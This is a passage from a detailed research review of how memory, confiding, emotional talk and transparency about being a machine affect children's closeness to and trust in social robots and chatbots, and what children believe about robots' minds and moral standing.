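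Children aged 7 to 10 generally showed more positive emotion when PIPER had a memory, while those aged 4 to 6 showed more when it didn't. Leite and colleagues suggest that the younger children may have found simple questions more familiar, enjoyed having more to answer, or missed the hints that PIPER knew them. But the guess at the end seemed to please both age groups. In that last conversation, children who heard the guess showed positive emotion in 36% of the relevant turns, compared with 16% in the memory group and 21% in the control group. The groups differed significantly overall, with the version of PIPER accounting for about 11% of the variation (η² = 0.11), but neither version with memory differed significantly from the control.

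The children's own ratings are weaker evidence for the age difference. Among the younger children, average liking for PIPER rose from 4.14 to 4.64 out of 5 in the control group and did not rise in the other two groups. However, those in the guessing group started at 4.82, before PIPER had shown any memory, and also ended at 4.64.

Children also gave a sticker to the robot they thought was smartest of three they had met. Nine children in the control group, 13 in the memory group and 16 in the guessing group chose PIPER. Leite and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but their test statistic (5.24, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to p = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

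### Five conversations with Hero

An hour is too short to show whether memory helps a bond last. Ligthart and colleagues followed 46 Dutch schoolchildren, all aged 8 to 10 except for one 11-year-old, through five conversations of about 15 minutes over two months. Hero worked without a hidden operator and told a continuing story about training for the Robot Olympics. From the second session, about half the children talked to a version with memory. The others heard generic lines of the same length:

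| Use of memory | Hero with memory | Hero without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | "I know you like sheep" | "I learned about dogs" |
| Choosing a topic | A chat that matches the child's interests | A chat picked at random |
| Introducing new content | "Let's talk about your favorite sport, taekwondo" | "Let's talk about a cool sport, football" |
| Greeting | A secret handshake the child helped to invent | A wave |

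The control version also never used the child's name or let her choices in the story affect later sessions. The experiment compared a personalized robot with a generic one, so it can't show how much each kind of memory contributed.

Closeness was similar in the two groups after the first and third sessions. By the fifth it had fallen in both, but it fell less in the group whose Hero had memory, to 3.95 out of 5 compared with 3.41. This difference is large, as the version of Hero accounted for 40% of the variation in final scores (partial η² = 0.40). After the last session, children whose Hero had memory were also more willing to continue, with a median of 4.8 out of 5 compared with 4.3 (d = 0.85, where researchers usually call 0.8 large). There was weaker evidence that willingness changed differently in the two groups over all five sessions (p = 0.07).

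On average, 36% of the children smiled when Hero mentioned something personal, compared with 6% at the generic line, though only one person coded the videos. Hero's memory did not lead children to say more about themselves.

Ligthart and colleagues suggest that children at first rate the friendship they hope to have with a robot, and later the one they actually have. If so, the fall in closeness may partly reflect more realistic answers. Closeness may also have fallen because the robot was no longer new. Either way, the robot's memory only slowed the decline.

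### After nine months

*Back to School* (Ligthart, De Droog and colleagues, 2024) studied children's reunion with a robot that taught multiplication through stories about its invented past jobs. Children had three sessions within a week, and 113 of them, by then aged 9 to 12, had a fourth nine months later. The robot again followed a script without a hidden operator. The version with memory greeted each child by name, performed their handshake and recalled five of the child's interests or preferences. The version without memory waved and said it was nice to see the child again.

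Children who met the robot with memory felt much more remembered than the other children (d = 0.91). The two groups' relationship scores differed only slightly after the break, with medians of 3.8 and 3.6 out of 4 (d = 0.37, p = 0.048), and had not differed significantly before it. Children who felt more remembered were slightly more likely to say the robot felt like a friend, but no more likely to want to meet it again.

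Some children felt remembered by a robot that had stored nothing about them. In interviews, 19% of those in the control group wrongly thought it had recalled their name, interests or handshake, and some felt remembered just because it said "nice to see you again". A company could therefore give children some sense of a shared past with a friendly phrase alone.

Real memories can also become outdated. Children found personalised maths stories more interesting than generic ones in the first week, but not in the fourth session, when about 60% of the personalised stories used answers from nine months earlier. The children may have outgrown their old favourites, forgotten what they had said, or never cared much about an animal they had named only because the robot asked.

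The share of interviewed children who said the robot suited them because they had similar interests rose from 15% before the break to 40% after it. Many pointed to facts it had recalled. But the robot's apparent tastes could come from the child's own answers. If a child had named orange as her favourite colour, the robot might say it had a friend with an orange head. An 8-year-old who finds that another child also loves horses has learned something about that child, but a robot with this software would have "liked" whatever she named.

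### A tutor that helped more and was liked less

In *I Remember You! Interaction with Memory for an Empathic Virtual Robotic Tutor*, Hastie, Lim and colleagues had an on-screen robot guide children through a treasure hunt that tested map reading. According to Leite and colleagues, children did better at the task when the tutor referred to a previous session, but they liked the tutor less and found its instructions harder to follow. Leite and colleagues' summary doesn't give the children's ages, so the result is hard to relate to the age difference with PIPER.

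One possible explanation is that a reminder gives the child more to listen to while she tries to read a map. It may also make her think of an earlier mistake. Hero mostly recalled pleasant things, such as pets and favourite foods, which may partly explain why children smiled.

### Memory in language-model characters

There seems to be no published experiment in which some children talk to a language-model character with memory and others to the same character without it. The closest evidence from children comes from the summer-school workshop in *If My Toy Could Talk*. There, 36 of 68 children aged 7 to 9 tested their chatbot toy's memory, often by asking "What's my name?" One child named the toy and asked it the next day what it was called. Another gradually extended a toy's name from Stitch to "Stitch Hawaii McCauley" and told the toy it had a sister called Angel.

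When a toy forgot or contradicted such details, children corrected or reminded it in 34 of 36 episodes. Many children of this age evidently expect a character to stay the same from one conversation to the next. But the workshop did not measure closeness, so it can't show whether children felt closer to a toy that remembered.

Developers can also test memory without children. In *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026), a second language model played a young child talking to an AI toy called Hanna. The model was told to bring up an old topic as vaguely as possible and see what the toy remembered. Developers can use this kind of test to check whether the toy retrieves the right fact, but not to learn how a 5-year-old feels when it does.

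The clearest experiment with a language-model character used adults. Aschenbrenner and colleagues showed 43 people, mostly university students, two videos of the character, Kim, answering the same six prompts. In one video, Kim suggested ordering pizza. In the other, it suggested the comfort food the viewer had named in a questionnaire a week earlier. Viewers rated Kim as more sociable with memory than without (4.40 compared with 3.77 out of 7, d = 0.60), mainly because it seemed warmer and more trustworthy. They did not find it more disturbing with memory, though they already found it somewhat disturbing without (4.2 out of 7). The viewers were all adults and had never spoken to Kim, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of a shared history and none about children.

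### Why memory can bind

When someone remembers what we told them, it seems they cared enough to listen, and children may conclude the same about a robot. The nine-month study offers modest support for this, since feeling remembered correlated weakly with the strength of the relationship (0.19).

A shared history is also unique to the child and the character. The child helped invent both the secret handshake and Stitch's sister. *If My Toy Could Talk* cites research in which young children valued objects they had made more than equivalent ones made by others. Children might likewise place more value on a past they helped invent, though nobody seems to have tested this.

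That history also makes a character harder to leave, because the child would have to explain everything again to a new one. In the Dutch study, a few children aged 9 to 12 said they liked not having to answer the same questions twice. Stronger evidence comes from Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, probably written by users aged 13 to 17. One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another could have recreated a character on a different service, but felt that it wouldn't be the same companion. Some repeatedly reminded a character of things it had forgotten, and others grieved when an update changed its personality. These users were unusually involved and nobody verified their ages, so their posts can't show how often memory keeps a teenager on a service, or whether it would keep a 5-year-old there.

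### The child forgets and the record doesn't

In relationships between people, both sides usually forget. Dorri and Zwick (2025) call this mutual forgetting and argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* that relationships depend on it. Small embarrassments and quarrels fade, which makes it easier to forgive people and lets them change. In their view, a system that keeps a complete record while its user forgets gains power over her, because it can bring up things she can no longer check or put in context.

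Children have more to gain than adults from being forgotten, because they change so quickly. A boy who was afraid of the dark at 5 may not want his toy to mention it in front of a friend at 7. In the nine-month study, one child whose robot remembered nothing saw this as a chance to tell it more up-to-date things. The argument about power is still mostly theoretical, and the robots in these experiments kept only a few harmless facts.

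The researchers had limited those facts deliberately. Hero asked only about subjects like food, colours and animals, and its microphone was on for about three seconds per answer. The team entered children's names in advance to avoid sending them to Google, whose software recognised the speech. The record is harder to limit when an AI toy holds open-ended conversations. A 4-year-old may tell it about her parents' argument or her brother's illness without understanding that she is adding to a record or that her brother might object.

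A toy's software may fail to retrieve a child's name even though the company still has the recording in which she said it. In Namvarpour and colleagues' study, one user thought they had only hidden a conversation, then found most of their older chats missing. Another worried that a chatbot might keep data even with its history switched off. In both cases the company controlled the record. A way for families to view and delete memories would help only if it also covered the company's copies.

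A detailed record could also help a character influence the child. A stored fact that could make a bedtime story more comforting could also make a sales pitch harder to resist. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation and loss of privacy among the main risks of robots that adapt to their users, and argues that a physical body may increase both. A robot shares the user's room, and people may be more likely to see its personal remarks as intentional or caring.

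## Characters that voice feelings, and characters that say they are machines

A character can seem to care about a child by saying that it does, even if it remembers nothing about her. It may express sympathy, confide a weakness or promise always to be there. People who say such things usually feel something, so a child who hears them from a toy has some reason to think the toy has feelings too. A toy with feelings might also like her, mean well and keep its word.

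One account is that when a character voices feelings, children attribute human thoughts and feelings to it (anthropomorphism), which then makes them trust it more and feel closer to it. When van Straten and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of children and robots, there was little evidence for either step. Emotional exchanges were associated with greater closeness but not greater trust, and the studies did not consistently link closeness or trust to how human the robot seemed.

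Believing that a character has a mind can also unsettle a child. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), children made up stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both. Those who strongly believed that the chatbot could see or hear showed more activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex when they were alone with it. Children with more of this activity tended to feel more scared by the end.

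### A robot that confides in children

Friends grow closer partly by confiding in each other, and from about age 9 children connect confiding with intimacy. Psychologists call it self-disclosure when a person shares something private that others would be unlikely to learn, often something that exposes a weakness. Sharing facts that a person would tell anyone, such as where she was born, is only self-description.

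In *On sharing and caring*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps a robot to confide in children. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 293 children aged 7 to 10 each spent three or four minutes asking the robot Nao eight questions from a sheet, such as how old it was. The study used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a person controls the robot from out of sight. Nao gave some children plain facts, such as that newer robots would come along but no younger ones. It told others that researchers would replace it if it began to malfunction, and it began some remarks with phrases like "I usually don't talk about this".

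The robot's confiding made almost no difference to children's bond with it. Average closeness was 3.50 out of 5 with the confiding robot and 3.54 with the factual one, while trust was 3.98 and 3.97. Children who heard the confidences rated the robot slightly lower on understanding their feelings (3.25 compared with 3.45, p = 0.044).

Some children doubted that the robot's secrets were really secret, since it was talking to many other children in the same experiment. Others may have felt uncomfortable when a stranger shared its troubles within minutes of meeting them. The children told the robot nothing private in return, perhaps because their relatives could stay in the room. The children's own sharing may matter more than the robot's. *Getting acquainted* argues that a robot should help children talk about themselves, citing research in which partners' moods improved more when they felt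 they had disclosed more.

The experiment also didn't test a robot that says it is lonely or loves the child, because everything Nao confided was about its limits as a machine. In an earlier study that van Straten and colleagues cite, high-school students felt closer to a robot, and trusted it more, if it gradually revealed worry, embarrassment, stress and loneliness than if it gave only facts. The two studies' results may differ because of what the robots confided or because of the participants' ages, so the earlier result is a poor guide to how a 7-year-old would respond.

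A simpler technique worked better at the museum. With about half the children, Nao asked four questions back, such as what sport they liked, and gave a short, neutral response to each answer. These children trusted it more than the others did (4.09 compared with 3.85) and were more inclined to believe that it understood their thoughts. In a mediation analysis, that belief accounted for a little under half of the gain in trust. Closeness barely changed (3.55 compared with 3.49). Asking questions also made the conversation longer, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

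Confiding may work differently with younger children. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, the study with children aged 3 to 8, an experimenter told some of them that Tega's ears were hidden under its fur and didn't always work well. Tega then said that it needed help and practice. Children who heard this were more accepting of its poor hearing. If Tega also adapted its speech to theirs, they were more likely to see it as humanlike and to do something it asked. Because the two techniques were combined, it isn't clear how much the confession contributed to those last two effects.

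### When an adult explains what a robot lacks

Adults can tell children that a character is a machine, but early attempts at such transparency had little effect. Researchers explained to children how a robot worked, let them watch somebody program it, or introduced it as a machine rather than a friend, but the children still attributed thoughts, feelings or free will to it. One reason may be that children think a robot can be built by people and still have a mind.

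In an experiment reported in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) told children that a robot lacked a human mind, instead of describing its machinery. They studied 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged 8 and 9. Each child spent about 12 minutes with the robot, Nao, which chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant operated it remotely, while an experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times.

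For half the children, the interruptions were about other things, such as the dragons and witches in fairy tales. The other half heard that robots have no favourite things, feel neither happy nor sad, and don't care if they lose a game. The experimenter also demonstrated Nao's limits. When Nao asked about food, she encouraged the child to answer "pizza", then pointed out that Nao couldn't respond properly because its computer contained only sentences about fries and pancakes. Later she turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it carried on talking. Nao said the same things to both groups.

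The explanations greatly reduced anthropomorphism. Children who heard them averaged 1.60 out of 5 on questions about whether Nao could think for itself, choose what it did, or be happy and angry, compared with 3.53 in the other group. Those questions closely matched what the experimenter had just said, so the children may partly have been repeating it. But the difference was also large on a second scale with less overlap (2.22 compared with 3.53).

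Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89. The children may have become less sure that the robot, Nao, was honest and meant well. They may also have felt that it had hidden its limits, since the adult kept revealing things that Nao had not mentioned.

Closeness was 3.75 with the explanations and 3.89 without, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Van Straten and colleagues point out that children of this age also feel close to animals, comfort objects and imaginary companions, so they may not need to believe that a friend is human or even alive. In 2021 the University of Amsterdam reported van Straten's conclusion that children might gain the benefits of friendship with a robot without anyone deceiving them about what it can do.

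This conclusion relies heavily on a result that was not statistically significant. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.38 to +0.10 for the change in closeness. Closeness may therefore not have changed, or it may have fallen almost as much as trust did.

### When the operator is visible, and when the robot speaks for itself

The Amsterdam group next tried showing children that a person controlled the robot. *The wizard and I* (2022) reports an experiment with 168 children aged 7 to 10, who each met Nao once. Some could see that a person was operating it, and others could not. The researchers separately varied whether Nao described itself. Children who knew about the operator saw Nao as less autonomous and less human. Those who heard it describe itself saw it as less similar to themselves. Neither change affected closeness or trust.

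*Transparent robots* (2023) reports the most recent experiment in the series, in which 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or gave no such information. Children who were told this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less. They also anthropomorphized it less, which statistically explained part of both effects, as the two-step account predicts. Feeling less similar to the robot helped explain only the drop in closeness.

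Sample size may partly explain the different results for closeness in 2020 and 2023. The 2020 experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect. The 2023 experiment had nearly twice as many children, which gave it a better chance of detecting a small fall in closeness, so the two results may not conflict.

Who gave the explanation may also matter. In their 2020 study, van Straten and colleagues had an adult give it, because children find adults more credible than robots and because a robot that explains its own limits seems to know itself. For both reasons, the explanation should have had a stronger effect coming from an adult. But a child can treat an adult's commentary as something outside the game, much as she can hear "it's only a teddy" and carry on playing. The same information may be harder to ignore when it comes from the character she is trying to befriend. To test this, researchers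 would need to give two groups of children the same explanation, with one group hearing it from the robot and the other from an adult.

The content of the explanation differed too. A child who learns that somebody is operating a robot knows where its words come from, but she can still believe that somebody cares about her. She may even trust the robot more if she thinks a kind adult is answering. This could explain why anthropomorphism fell in the remote-operation experiment but trust and closeness did not. The fall may also have been too small to affect them. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about the mediation analysis in the 2023 experiment, because the researchers randomised what children heard, not how human they thought the robot was.

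Knowing that a character is artificial doesn't always determine how a user feels about it. One Reddit user in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues, probably a teenager, understood that a chatbot was artificial but still felt responsible towards it, so an offline relationship seemed like a possible betrayal.

All these transparency experiments involved children in middle childhood. Van Straten and colleagues note that children develop their ability to tell what is real in the media from about age 8, so a 4-year-old might understand much less of the same explanation. Some of the explanations would also be wrong for an AI toy. The experimenter told children that they couldn't really talk to Nao because it could say only what was already in its computer. A toy with a language model could have replied about pizza, and a child who had been told otherwise might conclude that it understood her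 after all. An explanation for today's toys would have to account for their fluent replies, which is harder to demonstrate than Nao's lack of a sentence about pizza.

### Two chatbots and a bad day at school

Evidence about the style of current chatbots comes from older children. For *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) recruited online 284 pairs, each made up of an American parent and an adolescent aged 11 to 15. Each person read two conversations in which a chatbot comforted a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both conversations with the language model GPT-4.5 and kept them close in length, at 175 and 179 words.

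One chatbot used a relational style. It referred to itself as "I", said that it cared and was proud of the student, and promised, "I've got your back no matter what happens." The other used a transparent style. It said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and it talked about what many students feel and what research shows about teamwork. Both encouraged the student to speak to the group.

Adolescents rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

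| Rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Every difference except the one in helpfulness was statistically significant. Of the 253 adolescents who preferred one chatbot or liked both equally, 66.8% preferred the relational one, 13.8% preferred the transparent one, and 19.4% had no preference. Another 27 didn't want to chat with either, and four were unsure. Parents also leaned towards the relational style, but less strongly, with 53.4% choosing it and 28.8% the transparent one.

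Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a chatbot could be transparent without becoming less useful. The evidence for similar helpfulness is weak, and adolescents probably found the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful. The gap in helpfulness ratings (0.41) was larger than the statistically significant gap in trust (0.31). Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, a simple comparison of the helpfulness ratings would also be significant. The difference was not significant in the reported test (p = 0.082), presumably because that test adjusted for background characteristics such as age.

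### Who preferred the relational style

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than the other adolescents. They averaged 46.6 on a scale where 50 is typical and the standard deviation is 10, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the transparent chatbot and 50.7 for those who liked both. Their peer relationships were also poorer than those of the group that liked both, but not significantly poorer than those of the group that preferred the transparent one. They reported more anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9) and more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6) than the group that preferred the transparent chatbot. Parent-reported depressive symptoms did not differ significantly.

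Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. However, the adolescents who preferred it had anxiety scores close to the typical score of 50. The unusual group was the adolescents who preferred transparency, who were less anxious than average and numbered only about 35. An adolescent with a difficult family life may well look for warmth in a chatbot, but the survey can't show whether such preferences lead to dependence. It also can't rule out that some other factor causes both the preference and the anxiety.

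### What the comparison leaves out

The adolescents in the experiment read 175 words about a fictional student's problem instead of talking to a chatbot. Their responses can't show how they would feel after weeks of conversations about their own lives. An actual chatbot might also become less convincing if it gave the same reassurance every day.

Adolescents rated their closeness to each chatbot on a single item, from "not emotionally close" to "emotionally close". They were reading somebody else's conversation, so some may have rated how affectionate the chatbot sounded towards the student rather than any bond they felt with it themselves. The Amsterdam questionnaire, by contrast, asked children whether Nao felt like a friend to them.

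The two conversations also differed in much more than transparency. The transparent chatbot mentioned its lack of feelings only once, in its first reply, and the other differences were mostly in tone. The relational chatbot asked whether the student wanted to talk about it, while the transparent one asked nothing. At the museum in Amsterdam, questions alone had raised trust among younger children. The student's lines differed too, with "awful" in one conversation and "wasn't good" in the other.

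Tone could plausibly explain much of the result. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), increasing a language model's warmth from the lowest to the highest level raised ratings of closeness by 0.76 points, while increasing its competence raised them by 0.41. Adolescents may respond differently, but a less warm chatbot could easily seem less close even if it never mentioned being a machine.

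The missing condition is a chatbot that is both warm and transparent. It might say, "I'm a computer program, so I don't get hurt feelings, but that sounds like a horrible afternoon. Which idea did you most want them to hear?" Kim and colleagues agree that a transparent style can be kind, and they suggest testing narrower elements such as first-person pronouns and particular promises. An experiment could give the chatbot a warm or neutral tone, with or without a statement about feelings, and let each adolescent discuss their own problems with one of the four versions.

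The 2020 experiment in Amsterdam comes close to this for children aged 8 and 9, because Nao's friendly script stayed the same while the adult added the explanations. Children who heard the explanations averaged 0.14 points lower on closeness, on a five-point scale, whereas Kim and colleagues' two chatbots differed by 0.79. The ages, measures and characters differ too much to compare the results directly, but the contrast is another reason to suspect that much of the larger gap came from tone.

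Promises need to be tested separately from statements about feelings. A chatbot could say "I've got your back no matter what happens" straight after explaining that it is a machine, because the promise doesn't imply that it has feelings. An 11-year-old could accept that the chatbot feels nothing and still count on it to be there.

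## What children believe about a character's mind and moral standing

A child may believe that a talking toy is alive, thinks, feels, or has moral standing, meaning that it matters for its own sake and people can wrong it. She can hold any of these beliefs without the others. A 6-year-old might say that her bear is clever and gets lonely, but isn't alive because it runs on batteries.

Preschoolers in one study were more likely to say that a robot dog had mental states and should not be mistreated than that it was alive. For *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2004) interviewed 80 children, aged from almost 3 to just over 6, while they played with the robot dog AIBO. On average, 25% answered that it was alive, 66% that it had mental states such as happiness or intentions, and 63% that people should not mistreat it.

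The children gave almost the same answers about a stuffed dog (20%, 64% and 67%), so some of them may have been pretending in both cases. But they flinched from AIBO or acted warily towards it 143 times, and did so only once with the stuffed dog. They moved the stuffed dog about or gave it a voice 207 times, compared with 20 times for AIBO. Kahn and colleagues think this difference counts against pretence, since the children reacted to AIBO much as they might to a live dog. But a child can also jump back from a remote-controlled car, so a flinch doesn't show that she thinks a toy has feelings.

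In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) showed 127 children aged 4 to 11 short videos of Alexa, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner and the robot Nao. The children's answers formed three groups: experience (such as hunger, pain and fear), mind (such as thinking and knowing good from bad) and moral treatment (whether it was okay to hit the device or yell at it). For Alexa, answers about having feelings and getting upset were grouped with answers about thinking rather than those about hunger and pain, so the children seem to have seen Alexa as having a mind but no body.

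On a scale from 0 to 3, children credited Nao and Alexa with similar amounts of mind (1.19 and 1.06) and the Roomba with less (0.66). Yet they thought it about equally wrong to mistreat any of the three (averages between 1.84 and 1.95). Their reasons may explain this, because a child can object to mistreatment without giving the robot moral standing. One 10-year-old objected to yelling because it might break the microphone sensors. Another did give the robot moral standing, saying it would "actually feel really sad".

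*Empathy or Utility* (Oh, Zhang and Xu, 2025) reports the reasons 80 children aged 4 to 8 gave for treating a partner well, after they had told stories with either a person or an AI. The children thought they should treat both well, the person because of the person's needs and feelings, and the AI so that it would keep working. They denied that the AI had feelings. So a parent who hears a 5-year-old say "don't hit the robot" can't tell from this alone what the child believes about its mind.

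### The robot in the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known study of whether children think a robot can be wronged. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot operated by a hidden person. Robovie told them about the coral in an aquarium, complimented them on their shoes but got the colour wrong, and asked for a hug, which 94% gave.

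During a game of I Spy, a second experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn and told the robot to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that it didn't matter to Robovie. Robovie replied that it did matter and that the remark had hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark. Hardly any of the children spoke during the argument, though more than half looked at the experimenter they already knew.

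In a 50-minute interview afterwards, 54% of the children said it was not all right to have put Robovie in the closet. 
When asked about a person in a similar situation, 98% said it was not all right, and every child thought it was all right to put a broom in the closet. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted a judgement as moral only if the child called the act wrong, said it would still be wrong in a country where people did it all the time, and gave a reason based on fairness or harm. On this test, 31% made a moral judgement about Robovie and 74% about a person.

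The children's beliefs about friendship, ownership and pay did not fit together as they would for a human being:

| Answer about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| It should be paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
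| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

Most children would accept Robovie as a friend, but few objected to somebody buying it. The wording may have contributed, because the interviewer asked whether a person "can" own or sell Robovie, which a child could take as a question about what people are allowed to do with robots. When the interviewer described a world without humans and asked whether it was all right for aliens to sell such robots, 63% said it was not.

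Eight of the 90 children gave Robovie high moral standing, meaning they thought it could be wronged, but scored it only low to moderate as a thinking, feeling or social being. A larger group of 28 scored it high on mind and friendship but only moderately on moral standing.

The study had no version in which Robovie went without pleading, so it can't show how much the pleading affected the children's answers. Most of the children thought the robot was acting by itself. When the interviewer mentioned another child who thought somebody at a computer was controlling it, 81% disagreed.

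Children responded similarly to a humanoid robot already on sale to families. In *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot* (Shen, 2015), 120 children, aged 8 to 9 or 14 to 15, met either the robot or a similar character on a screen, then saw an adult hit it with a book. Most who met the robot judged that the adult had a moral duty not to hit it. Those who met the character on the screen were less likely to say this, which suggests that a toy may draw more moral concern than a chatbot in an app. Many of the children reasoned about "artificial emotion", the idea that a robot can have something like feelings without having human ones.

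### How the answers change with age

In most of these studies, younger children attribute more to machines than older children do. In Flanagan and colleagues' study of 4- to 11-year-olds, belief that the devices had experiences and minds and deserved good treatment fell with age. From about 8, children began to recognise that a device's programming could prevent it from acting differently, but until about 10 they tended to think it could have chosen not to hurt somebody.

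Belief in feelings seems to fade faster than belief in thinking. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, told 116 children aged 4 to 13, and a separate group of 156 adults, about a boy who pushed or insulted a victim called Drew. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear. Participants rated Drew's mental abilities from 0 to 3:

| Drew is | Thinking: children | Thinking: adults | Feeling: children | Feeling: adults |
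|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boy | 2.26 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| A robot | 2.19 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 0.34 |
| A toy bear | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.29 |

Adults still thought the robot could plan and remember, but they saw it as barely more capable of feeling than the bear. In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, older children were more accepting of hurting the robot. Children's beliefs about feeling predicted these judgements better than their beliefs about thinking. This makes sense, because an insult is unlikely to hurt something that can think but not feel.

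Reinecke and colleagues also tested whether children would give something up for a robot. Another 151 children aged 5 to 10 could keep four tokens towards a prize or give some away. Their gifts to the robot did not differ significantly from their gifts to a boy, though older children gave the robot less. But some children gave tokens to a rock too. The children chose in front of an experimenter, so they may have been playing along or trying to look generous.

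Not every study finds this decline with age. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, describe a study of children aged 7 to 15 in which 74% said AIBO could have feelings and 21% said it was alive, with no significant difference by age. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* also found no link between age and the mental abilities children attributed to a virtual teacher called SmartBot, and suggests that the decline may come later when a character has no body. All these studies compared different children at one point in time, so they can't show when a particular child's beliefs change. The 15-year-olds who met Robovie had grown up before voice assistants were common.

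As children grow up, they lose some beliefs about characters' minds but also learn to distinguish between kinds of mind. In *The Minds That Matter*, from age 7 or 8, children judged robots differently depending on whether the robots could think, feel or only have bodily states. They considered the robot that could feel the nicest and preferred to learn from the one that could think.

Most of this research used videos, pictures, or robots that followed a script or were controlled by a hidden operator. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies in which people under 18 used chatbots built on language models. They found that children held conflicting views of a chatbot at the same time and responded to it in morally inconsistent ways. Children also attributed human qualities to characters that didn't look human, and Jayathilake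 and Ma conclude that coherent conversation is enough for this. If so, the mixed beliefs children had about Robovie don't depend on its having a head and arms.

### A category between object and person

When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose, and one said, "he's half living, half not." Kahn and colleagues propose that such robots may be a new category of being, neither object nor person. They compare the choice to being asked whether an orange object is red or yellow, when orange is a colour of its own.

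Severson and Carlson describe the evidence the proposal would need. Children's answers would have to cut across the old categories and be sincere rather than pretend. Children might also see a robot's abilities as serving the same functions as human abilities but working differently. The beliefs would have to persist as children grew up and be more common in generations raised with such robots.

Children's answers don't fit the traditional division between living beings and objects. Children as young as 4 rarely say that a robot is alive, but still say that it can think and feel. The evidence on whether these beliefs last into adulthood is mixed. Adults mostly stop believing that robots feel, but still believe that they think, which distinguishes robots from both ordinary objects and people.

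Another, simpler explanation is that children think of robots as computers and believe computers can do a lot. When Flanagan and colleagues asked whether each device was more like a computer or a person, children of all ages placed all three nearer the computer, though Nao came closest to the middle. But this question, too, offered only two categories, and children may not think robots belong in either. A better test would let children sort robots, people, dolls and computers into groups they choose themselves.

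### Stories with a red panda

Brain imaging lets researchers study these beliefs without relying only on what a 5-year-old says. The storytelling study *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* involved 23 children aged 5 and 6 and a chatbot called Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on the language model GPT-4. A researcher checked everything Fluffo said before the children heard it.

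After telling stories with Fluffo, with a parent and with both, the children answered yes-or-no questions about each partner, five on each topic. On average, they said yes to 4.4 questions about whether Fluffo could know and learn things, 4.0 about seeing and hearing, and 3.6 about emotions. For their parents, all three averages were above 4.8. Some children may have answered as part of the pretend story, because the researchers had introduced Fluffo as a fictional character who lived in the nearby mountains.

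During the stories, the children wore caps that measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain with near-infrared light. Recordings from 18 children were usable. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who believed it could see and hear had more activity in an area that people use to work out what others are thinking (a correlation of 0.68). When a parent joined in, the correlation reversed (−0.66). The researchers suggest that a parent can explain the chatbot's odd replies, so that the child has less to work out alone.

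The reversal is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new. The researchers also measured a child's activity in each session against her average across all three, so a child who was above her average with Fluffo alone had to be below it in at least one other session. Belief in Fluffo's senses was unrelated to activity in the session with the parent alone, so the opposite correlation in the joint session is roughly what this way of measuring activity would produce anyway.

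The link between this activity and feeling scared is weaker still. Children rated how scared they felt only once, after all three sessions, averaging 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4. Most were evidently not scared at all, so a few children could have produced the correlation. Children who saw more of a mind in Fluffo were no more likely to talk to it or choose it as a partner, but such a difference could easily go undetected in a study this small.

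### Does a character that voices feelings deceive the child?

Robovie told children that it was scared of the dark, and it wasn't. Many people feel that there is something wrong with building a toy that says such things to a child, even if she enjoys its company. The argument behind this feeling has five premises:

1. The character tells the child that it has feelings, for example that it loves her.
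2. It has no such feelings.
3. The child believes what it tells her.
4. The company that makes it intends her to believe this, or can foresee that she will.
5. Anyone who gains a child's affection or obedience through a false belief of this kind wrongs her.

It follows that the company wrongs the child. The toy can't be the liar, because on this argument it has no mind and so can't intend anything.

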